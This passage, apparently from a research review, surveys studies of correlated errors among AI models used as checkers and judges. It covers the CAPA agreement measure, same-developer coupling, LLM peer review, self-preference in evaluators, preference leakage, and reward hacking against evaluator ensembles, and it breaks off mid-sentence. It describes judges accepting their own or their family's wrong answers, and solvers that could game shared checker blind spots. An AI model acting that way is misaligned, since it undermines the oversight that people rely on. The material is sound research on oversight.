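Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. Both errors are to be expected from a checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers.

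### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Two very accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this with a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It compares two models' actual rate of agreement with the rate expected if their accuracies were unchanged but their errors were independent.

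For each question, the observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign to the options. If one model assigns 0.7 and 0.3 to two options and the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The overall observed agreement is the average over all questions.

For the expected agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probability that each model gives the correct option, which is close to its accuracy if its confidence is well calibrated. If every question has m options,

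expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (m − 1).

The second part assumes that wrong answers fall evenly over the wrong options. Then

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

CAPA has the same form as the kappa used to measure agreement between constitutional evaluators. A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always fully confident. By chance, they would agree on a fraction 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 = 0.653 of the questions. If both are right on 70% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 7%, they agree on 77%, and CAPA is (0.77 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.34.

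An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model is right or wrong, so it would rate two models that always give different wrong answers as perfectly consistent. CAPA counts those answers as disagreement. It also reflects that one model's probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 for two answers are nearly the same as another's 0.51 and 0.49, although their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises as models become more capable, and Kim and colleagues found the same for agreement on wrong answers. If this trend holds, better models will leave fewer errors, but another model of similar ability will miss a larger share of them. The total number of shared errors can still fall. For example, two checkers that each miss 20% of errors with a correlation of 0.4 jointly miss 10.4%, while two that each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.7 jointly miss 3.6%.

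Differences between models can also be useful in training. Across 12 pairs of models, the stronger model gained more from training on the weaker model's answers when the two made less similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues think this is because the weaker model's answers then contained more information that the stronger model lacked.

### Does a different developer help?

If models from the same developer fail together more often than models from different developers, choosing a checker from another developer should help. At the machine-learning conference ICML, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) presented estimates of this for ten judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The models judged whether search results were relevant, comments were toxic and summaries were correct.

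Their method estimates a "coupling" for each pair of judges. A coupling of zero means that, once the true label and the other judges' votes are known, one judge's vote does not help predict the other's. A positive coupling means that the two tend to vote "yes" together more than the label explains. Couplings are not correlations, so they cannot be used in Kish's formula, but they can be used to compare pairs of judges from the same developer with pairs from different developers.

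| Pair of judges | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from Anthropic | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.316 |
| Both from Meta | 0.397 | 0.488 | 0.152 |
| Both from DeepSeek | 0.475 | 0.572 | 0.098 |
| From different developers | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.111 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues write that couplings are consistently higher within model families. This is true in eight of their nine comparisons. The exception is DeepSeek, whose models were slightly less coupled on summaries than models from different developers. The difference is clear for toxicity, but for relevance a judge from another developer was nearly as dependent as one from the same developer.

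The method infers the true labels from the votes. If nearly all the judges share an error, it may treat their verdict as correct, so its estimates could miss the most widely shared mistakes. The method can still recover information that a vote loses. On relevance, taking the couplings into account raised accuracy from 82.0% with an ordinary weighted vote to 91.2%. Kohli had found that standard ways of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, but did not test this method.

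Sharing a developer mattered even less in Kohli's panel. Pairs of judges from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs all joined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

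Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairs of models with less correlated errors also miss fewer of the same false claims. They had pairs drawn from 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge the same true and false claims. For this comparison, they read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

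The formula for unequal checkers shows how this can happen. If two checkers from one family each miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.36, then 9.8% of errors get past both. Replacing one with a checker from another family that misses 25%, with a correlation of 0.26, only lowers that share to 9.5%, because the extra misses cancel almost all the benefit of the lower correlation. If the new checker were as accurate as the old one, the share would be 8.2%. Across all the pairs, the share of false claims that both checkers accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular models mattered much more than whether they came from the same family.

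### Eight models as reviewers

In these tests, a model gives a single label, while checking reasoning usually involves reading a long argument and finding what is wrong with it. Peer review is closer to that. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences and compared their reviews with the human reviewers' recorded judgments. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) lists the models' families as Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

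An individual model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But the panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. The eight reviews combined still left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

Wei and colleagues' figure of 2.4 to 3.0 compares the panel with real reviewers, whose errors also correlate to some extent. Kohli's effective number looks similar, but it counts hypothetical independent judges.

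Wei and colleagues also had the models go through the later stages of review. As in multi-agent debate, the reviewers came to agree more, but their shared errors persisted. In separate tests, nine models each made a final decision on every paper. According to Newsroom America, all nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read reviews by models and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Part of this gap is to be expected because the conference based its decisions on those human reviews.

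The human judgments are also an imperfect standard. The models get no credit in the main count of missed weaknesses for problems that only they raised, some of which may have been real. If all eight models give less weight than people do to a paper's novelty, for example, their scores will differ from human scores in the same direction, which would count as correlated error whether or not the humans were right.

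A test with planted errors avoids this difficulty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 known errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93, so they often missed different errors. They shared a clear weakness in noticing missing information, since all seven errors that no system caught were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

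Litvak's result is more encouraging than the others, partly because a pooled list keeps errors that only one system noticed, while an average score or a majority vote can lose them. However, a pooled list also collects every system's false complaints, which Litvak did not count. It is also unclear whether real errors resemble the planted ones.

Most of the studies that give precise figures for shared error used models that developers have since replaced. Goel's judges included versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, many of Kim's models are older, and GPT-4o in Kohli's panel dates from 2024. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found substantial overlap in the errors of models from autumn 2026. They compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a model that writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted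 answer. Despite this difference in design, 96.0% of the other models' verdicts repeated Jev's answer on the errors that Jev was most confident about, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated those errors.

The choice of errors may exaggerate the overlap, because when a very confident judge disagrees with the label, the label is more likely than usual to be wrong. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, Jev and the other models gave lower scores on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case the models all departed from rules they had not been given.

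### Shared blind spots or bad questions?

Models may fail on the same questions because their training is similar. They learn from much the same public text, so they can pick up the same false claims. Developers also train some models on the output of others (distillation), which can pass on mistakes. Later training uses similar methods and rewards similar habits. But even models with nothing in common would fail on the same questions when those questions are hard, ambiguous or have wrong reference answers.

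Hard items alone can produce a sizeable correlation between two checkers' misses. Suppose both checkers catch every error in the easier half of a set and miss 40% of the errors in the harder half, independently of each other. Each misses 20% overall, but both miss 8%, twice what independence over the whole set would predict. The correlation is 0.25, although neither checker has learned anything from the other or from a common source. These joint misses harm users as much as any others, and replacing a checker with a different one of equal ability would not fix them, though a stronger one might.

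Wrong reference answers can produce an even larger correlation, and can make better models appear to have more similar errors. Suppose 2% of a test's questions have a wrong answer key, and both models are marked wrong on all of them. If the models err independently on 8% of the other questions, the measured correlation is 0.19. If they err on only 2%, it is 0.49, because the faulty questions make up a larger share of their recorded mistakes. This could explain part of the rise with capability that Goel and Kim and their colleagues report, though nobody knows how much.

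*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports how 37 models answered MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 hard exam questions. All 37 were marked wrong on the same 160 questions. On one of these, they all chose the same answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. On many of the remaining questions in this group, the models chose several different wrong answers, as one would expect if the questions were merely hard.

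CAPA and Kim's measure do not remove either effect. Both assume that models without shared tendencies would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. But exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. Some of the agreement on wrong answers therefore comes from the questions.

Ambiguity seems to explain only a little of the overlap, based on Kohli's labels from 100 people. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, the average correlation on MNLI fell from 0.391 to 0.060. This shuffling preserves the effect of shared ambiguity, so if ambiguity had caused most of the correlation, most of it should have remained. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67.

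The judges also often gave the same wrong answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label. If each judge had picked at random between the two wrong labels, all nine would have agreed about 0.4% of the time. "Contradiction" accounted for about half of the wrong labels on these 51 items but was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole set. The models seem to use that word more readily than people do. They may have learned this from similar training, or they may have read the word differently because the short prompt did not define it.

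However, human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, because people might find a question easy that most models find hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, estimated difficulty from the models' own answers to 27,842 questions. The statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Before adjusting for these, the median CAPA between models was 0.498. After the adjustment, the median correlation of the remaining errors was −0.018, which is close to zero. Zinner concludes that most of the overlap is consistent with shared difficulty. The groups of models that failed together also hardly matched the groups made by the same developer. A later test of ten systems found a small remaining dependence between model families.

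This adjustment removes too much to settle the issue. Zinner's analysis counts a question as difficult if many models get it wrong, even if they do so because they all learned the same false claim from the web. Adjusting for difficulty therefore also removes overlap caused by shared training. The result does suggest that, after this adjustment, particular pairs of models have little further overlap in their errors. A user who replaces one model with another of similar ability may therefore gain less than expected, whatever causes the errors that many models share.

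The table compares what each design can rule out.

| Study | Explanation it largely rules out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues | Agreement that comes only from both models being right | Tempting options, wrong answer keys, shared training |
| Kohli | Human disagreement as the main cause | Items that only models find hard, shared training |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Each judge's own tendency to vote yes or no | Hard items, shared training |
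| Wei and colleagues | Papers that are equally hard for people and models | Standards that models share and people do not, shared training |
| Litvak | Wrong reference labels | Errors that are hard for any reader to notice, shared training |
| Zinner | Large overlap between particular pairs beyond general difficulty | Difficulty that itself comes from shared training |

None of these studies isolates the effect of training data. Balasubramanian and colleagues name shared data and similar post-training as reasons for the dependence within families, but their experiment did not vary either. Models from one developer usually share much of their data, architecture and post-training, so comparing models by developer cannot separate these causes. The small difference between same-family and cross-family pairs could mean that training data matters little, or that all developers use very similar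 data.

To tell these apart, researchers would need to train several models with the same architecture, methods and amount of text, but vary how much of that text the models share. If models trained on separate text made fewer mistakes in common on the same carefully checked questions, the difference would be due to the data. Researchers could also insert a false claim into the training text of some models and see whether the others catch it.

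## Are checkers lenient towards their own model or family?

A checker may be more lenient towards solutions from its own model or family, though it can also share a solver's blind spots without treating that solver's work differently. It may accept a wrong solution because it would have made the same mistake, or rate a solution too highly because of the way it is written. For example, a model that does not know when two rates can be multiplied will pass its own wrong answer about the late buses. A model shows self-preference if it ranks its own essay above a better one because the essay has the tone and layout it would have used. Rewording the texts might remove the preference for the essay, but the model would still accept the wrong answer about the buses.

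### What a check adds to a solver

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models as solvers and checkers. The nine tasks ranged from Sudoku and competition mathematics to exam questions in the social sciences. To measure how much a checker helps a particular solver, they defined

verifier gain = precision of the checker − accuracy of the solver.

If a solver is right 60% of the time, a checker that accepts 90% of its right solutions and 30% of its wrong ones has a precision of 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver's accuracy.

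Verifier gain is the right measure for a user who keeps only accepted solutions. Lu and colleagues also use it to estimate how much a solver improves if it keeps trying until the checker accepts, but this estimate can be far too high. Suppose a solver always gets the same half of the problems right and the other half wrong. The same checker would have a precision of 75% and a gain of 25 points, but trying again would not help, because the solver would keep failing on the hard half until the checker accepted a wrong solution. Still, when the researchers let solvers try up to ten times, solver-checker pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more, so the measure is useful for comparing pairs.

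Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when they checked solutions from other models in their family, and largest when they checked solutions from other families. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

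Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong solutions from themselves or their own family more often than weaker models did, but accepted wrong solutions from other families slightly less often.

### Why better solvers pass more of their own errors

The most likely reason is that slips make up a smaller share of a better solver's errors. Suppose a weak solver makes 100 errors, 70 of them slips and 30 from missing knowledge. On rereading its work, it catches 80% of the slips and none of the others, so it accepts 44 errors. A stronger solver with the same catch rates makes only 30 errors, 10 of them slips. It accepts 2 slips and all 20 of the others, for a total of 22. Its false acceptance rate is therefore higher (73% rather than 44%), even though it accepts half as many errors.

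A checker from the solver's family probably has many of the same gaps in knowledge. Lu and colleagues also found that the more the text of a checker's own solutions resembled that of the solver's, the more of the solver's errors it accepted, even when the two came from different families.

They suggest that the gains from self-checking are also small because many reasoning models already check their work unprompted, which leaves few errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

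Both explanations may be true, since unprompted checks would mostly remove slips and leave the errors that the model cannot recognise. But a model that writes "wait" may not have checked anything. Kang and colleagues found that such reflections mostly confirm the first answer. The families that check themselves most are also the best solvers, so comparing four families cannot separate the effect of self-checking from that of solving ability.

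A more basic weakness is that the comparison doesn't control for the solver's strength. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, but many of the solvers it checks from other families are much weaker and have more room to improve. The checker that adds 22 points to a solver with 60% accuracy adds only 3 to one with 95%. A weak solver's errors may also be easier to spot. A fairer test would give different checkers the same wrong answers.

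### Six models judge the same wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with questions about medical images. Six small models that can read images answered questions from five datasets. The models then each judged their own answers in a fresh context and accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. To see whether they were as lenient towards one another, the researchers had all six judge all 20,394 wrong answers without being told which model had written each one. The analysis allowed for some checkers being more lenient in general and some models' errors being easier to believe.

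All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance (the number accepted divided by the number rejected) were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high for a model's own wrong answers. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own comparable wrong answers.

In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models also accepted their own right answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the gap was about 18 points. The average difference between the two gaps, 7 points, is statistically clear, but it depends heavily on Gemma-4-E4B and would be about 3 points without that model. A checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the one given would behave similarly.

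Another experiment supports this account. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they repeated the same error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. Hiding a model's first answer from it therefore does little to make its second attempt independent. Relying on such checks can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 41.2% to 38.6% on average when Jin and colleagues fed the verdicts back to the models over five rounds of revision.

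The same model did better with a method that asked it a narrower question. If the model's second answer differed from its first, the method turned the difference into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a lesion is on. The model answered that question without seeing either earlier answer. The method accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative tested, but its average accuracy on right and wrong answers was only 61.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

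These false acceptance rates are probably higher than they would be outside medical imaging. In a smaller comparison, the rate at which models accepted wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for ordinary ones.

### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answers above a weak model's may be correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers, and looked at pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a competition mathematics problem, it was right to do so 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was the wrong one, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

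Both figures can be true because the model's own solution was rarely the wrong one. In 1,000 such pairs, for example, the model's own solution might be right in 960. If the model prefers its own solution in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, that preference is correct in 960 of 994 cases. But it is wrong in 34 of the 40 cases where a checker is needed.

Even the 86% need not be self-preference. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They kept the right answer beside it and calculated

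self-preference = how often the judge picks its own wrong answer − how often it picks the other model's.

They repeated four earlier studies with this control. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong answers slightly less often than other models' wrong answers (30.0% versus 36.5%). On open-ended requests, however, Gemma-2-9B still favored itself, picking its own inferior response 43.5% of the time and another model's only 20.6%.

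This is a good control for whether authorship affects the verdict, but it leaves out leniency that matters to someone who relies on a checker. If two models make the same mistake, a judge that shares it will accept it from both. The subtraction removes that leniency from the result, even though the user still receives the wrong answer.

The effect that remained after comparison with other models' errors was much larger in the medical study than in Roytburg's. One possible reason is that the medical study's checkers saw one answer at a time, whereas Roytburg's judges always saw a better answer beside the wrong one. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using a stricter control, found only limited evidence that it helped.

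### Precise criteria do not remove the problem

A rubric with precise criteria should leave less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge their own and one another's outputs, one criterion at a time. In two of the three benchmarks, a program could establish the correct verdict. One consisted of simple instructions, such as a ban on commas. The other consisted of programming tasks, where each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test. For each judge, they calculated

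self-preference ratio = false acceptance rate on its own outputs / average false acceptance rate on unrelated models' outputs.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and the difference from 1 was statistically clear for only two judges. On the programming tasks, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio comes from dividing by the very small rate at which it accepted other models' failures. A judge that accepted 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' would also have a ratio of 20.

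Pombal and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder for any judge to detect than other models' failures, by grouping the programs by how accurately the twelve judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. For gpt-oss-120b it was only 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of that model's leniency.

Writing style has little to do with whether code passes a test, so GPT-5 was probably accepting its own errors here, as the models in the medical study did. If it misread a task when writing the program, it could easily misread the task again when judging it.

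The third benchmark, of medical conversations, is more subjective because some criteria concern qualities such as tone. There was no ground truth, so the researchers used a majority vote of five other judges as the reference for GPT-5. After adjusting for its general strictness, GPT-5 overrated itself by nearly 5 points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B, which was not on the reference panel, overrated itself by about 11, but several judges slightly underrated themselves.

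### Ranking answers to doctors' questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing the writers' names. The main measure compares different judges' rankings of the same answer:

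answer rank bias = average place from the other seven judges − place from the answer's own model.

Comparing how different judges rank the same answer keeps a model from appearing biased just because its answers are good. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The table shows five of the eight models. The average places are calculated from how often each model ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

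| Model | Average place from itself | Average place from the others | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

A simple win rate would be a misleading measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also thought its answers were the best. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, but that was still slightly higher than the other judges ranked it. The bias is also limited by how highly the other judges rank a model. They put Opus in second place on average, so its bias could not have been much higher than one place, and the measured 0.97 is close to that maximum.

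In the main test, the judges had to score accuracy, usefulness, sources, verifiability and completeness before ranking the answers. Without these criteria, the average bias on a sample of 100 questions was 1.26 places, so the criteria seem to have made little difference. When the judges saw the writers' names, the bias on 200 questions fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

The judges were therefore probably responding to something in the answers themselves. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports this. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so there was no prose to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made the selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even if another model had made it, and labelling it as another model's lowered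 the score. These labels had a much clearer effect than the names in the medical study, perhaps because a judge does not always connect a product name with itself.

A preference for familiar writing can be reasonable. If a model's standard for a good medical answer is that it covers every exception, the model will write such answers and rank them highly. Doctors might agree with that standard, but Ansari and colleagues had not yet completed their comparison with doctors' judgments, so the study shows only how far each model departs from the other seven. Some of those departures may be correct.

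### Judging a model trained on one's own answers

A judge's preference for its own answers can also carry over to a different model trained on them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the original three models judge these "students" against one another.

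Their preference leakage score measures the percentage by which each student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers. For example, the score would be 23.6% if each student won about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other. Because both teachers judge the same students, a difference in the students' quality alone does not produce a positive score.

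Using GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

| Writer of the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same developer | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the training had left recognisable traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The effect was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

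It was also absent when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for the two kinds of student. The two models' preferences may have been too similar for either to favour its own student.

A solver and a checker from different developers can still be closely related, because the solver may have trained on solutions the checker wrote. Users often cannot find out whether it did. Models can also favour others from their own family without any known training link. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested four open model families and never let a judge score its own output. Judges still favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, according to the summary in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026).

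### Two studies that found no preference

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no sign of favouritism when judges marked exams against an official standard. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and marked all the answers. The Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 out of 1 and Sonnet's 0.886. The Sonnet judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. Both sets of judges scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, and the gap was larger when Luna was judging.

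The marking depended mostly on the official answer, although the title credits the rubric. When Lin removed the detailed criteria from twelve of the questions but kept any official answer, the marking barely changed. When Lin removed the official answer too, marks rose by 0.074, and reliability (the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers) fell from 0.89 to 0.63. Lin did not report whether favouritism appeared once both were removed. The official answers could explain why the result conflicts with the medical ranking study, where the judges had criteria but no official answers. The result is also less applicable to checkers, because nobody has an official answer to most of the questions for which a checker would be useful.

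The study is small, and no human examiner marked the answers. It also included only one model per family, so it cannot distinguish a checker favouring its own model from one favouring its family.

Żatuchin reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models had written descriptions of products, research papers and films, and each then chose between a model's description and one by a person. Żatuchin split the share of choices that went to the model's text into

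average + the writer's general appeal + the judge's general taste for model-written text + own-model premium.

The last term applies only when a model judges its own text. Over 21,828 choices, the premium was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so it could easily be zero. The analysis would very probably have detected a premium of 5 points but could have missed one of 2 or 3.

The five models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. More importantly, every choice was between a model's text and a person's. A model might favour its own text over another model's even if it prefers both to human writing by about the same margin. So the result does not contradict the medical ranking study, which compared models only with other models.

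### A taste that all the models share

Żatuchin's reanalysis did find that all five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones. They chose GPT-4's 77–95% of the time, whereas people did so only 36% of the time. The gap between models and people was at least 41 points, while the own-model premium was probably no more than about 4. Using a judge from another family could remove the premium but would leave most of the gap.

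People's choices are not necessarily correct, and the models may have detected real merits in those descriptions. But if models as a group overrate some quality of writing, such as confidence or polish, a checker from another family will overrate it too. A solver that learns to score well with one checker might then also score well with the others, even if its reasoning has not improved.

Comparing models with one another cannot reveal a bias they all share. The medical ranking study compares each judge with the other seven, so a fault they all overlook does not count as bias. For example, the judges as a group tended to favour longer answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, slightly more than the average advantage a model gave its own answer. Longer answers may be more complete, or the models may be treating length as a sign of quality even when it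 isn't. Doctors' judgments could help to distinguish these explanations, but adding a ninth model probably would not.

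## What makes a check more independent?

A checker can repeat a solver's error because it follows the solver's reasoning or because it has learned the same false claim. Reviewing in a new conversation can help only with the first kind of error. It doesn't remove a false claim the model has learned, so exposing that claim requires outside evidence, such as a program's output or a correction from someone who knows the claim is false.

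### The same model in a new conversation

In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, a mix of Python code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. Five errors were then planted in each piece, and the same model reviewed each one in four ways. A program counted a finding as correct if its location and wording matched a planted error closely enough.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that were correct | F1 |
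|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, piece only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New conversation, piece and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that a review in a new conversation clearly beat a single review in the old one. Song later found that in one run of the old-conversation reviews, 92% of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Those findings may not have been the model's own output, so Song dropped that run. The remaining gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. The review in a new conversation still beat a second review in the old one.

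A new conversation may add so little because an explicit request for a review is already enough to prompt the model to correct its errors. Models without reasoning training often ignored errors that appeared to be their own, but Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the faulty answer removed 89.3% of that blind spot on average, with the model's own working still in view. These models could therefore often correct the error once something prompted them to start.

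Repeating the review in further new conversations mostly adds false alarms. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), the reviewer read a piece, asked its author questions, and reviewed the piece again with the answers. The reviewer and the author were both Opus 4.6, in separate conversations. The second round raised the number of planted errors found per piece from 2.64 to 3.03 and the number of false alarms from 5.23 to 8.47, or about eight more false alarms for each extra error found. A second review that started from scratch found 3.10 errors and raised 9.70 false alarms per piece, though Song ran that version only once.

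Song's explanation is that reviewers start to invent errors once they have found the easy ones and still have to report something new. Reviewers who saw the questions and answers also began criticising the answers instead of the piece. Some of the false alarms may be real errors, since only planted errors counted and Opus may have made others when it wrote the pieces. Even so, a second pass is probably more useful for checking the first pass's complaints, as OSVerify's validator does, than for looking for more.

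Changing the model as well seems to help more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors in the same 30 pieces, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But on the 29 pieces where a comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught 52.4%, not clearly worse than the mixed pair's 56.6%, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The matching program may also have undercounted the errors Opus caught, because it compared each finding with a Korean description of the error, and Opus wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the run that produced the 56.7% figure.

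### Choosing checkers by their measured errors

Knowing who developed each model is a weak guide to which models fail together, so a more direct approach is to measure how their errors correlate. Suppose checkers A, B and C are equally accurate. A and B come from different developers, but their errors correlate at 0.8. C comes from the same developer as A, but its errors correlate with neither A's nor B's. By the formula behind the effective number of checkers, averaging the scores of A and B leaves 90% of a single checker's error variance (its average squared error), while averaging A and C leaves 50%. Averaging all three leaves 51%, so adding B at equal weight doesn't help. The best weighting, 47% for C and 26% each for A and B, lowers the figure slightly, to 47%.

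Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a limit on such panels in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose three checkers score a proof 8, 8 and 9 out of 10. They are accurate if the proof deserves an 8, but all three overrate it badly if it deserves a 4. The scores are the same in both cases, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish them. Disagreement between checkers reveals only the errors that averaging would reduce anyway.

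Measuring covariance (how far two checkers' errors vary together) therefore requires a good outside standard. If the standard is another model, its mistakes look exactly like an error that the whole panel shares, because every checker appears to be off by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards can solve this problem if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. An answer key and a model are more likely to meet this condition than two similar models.

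Shared error does more damage when the panel chooses among many solutions, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one that all the checkers overrate. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, and leaving aside any error that affects all solutions to a question equally,

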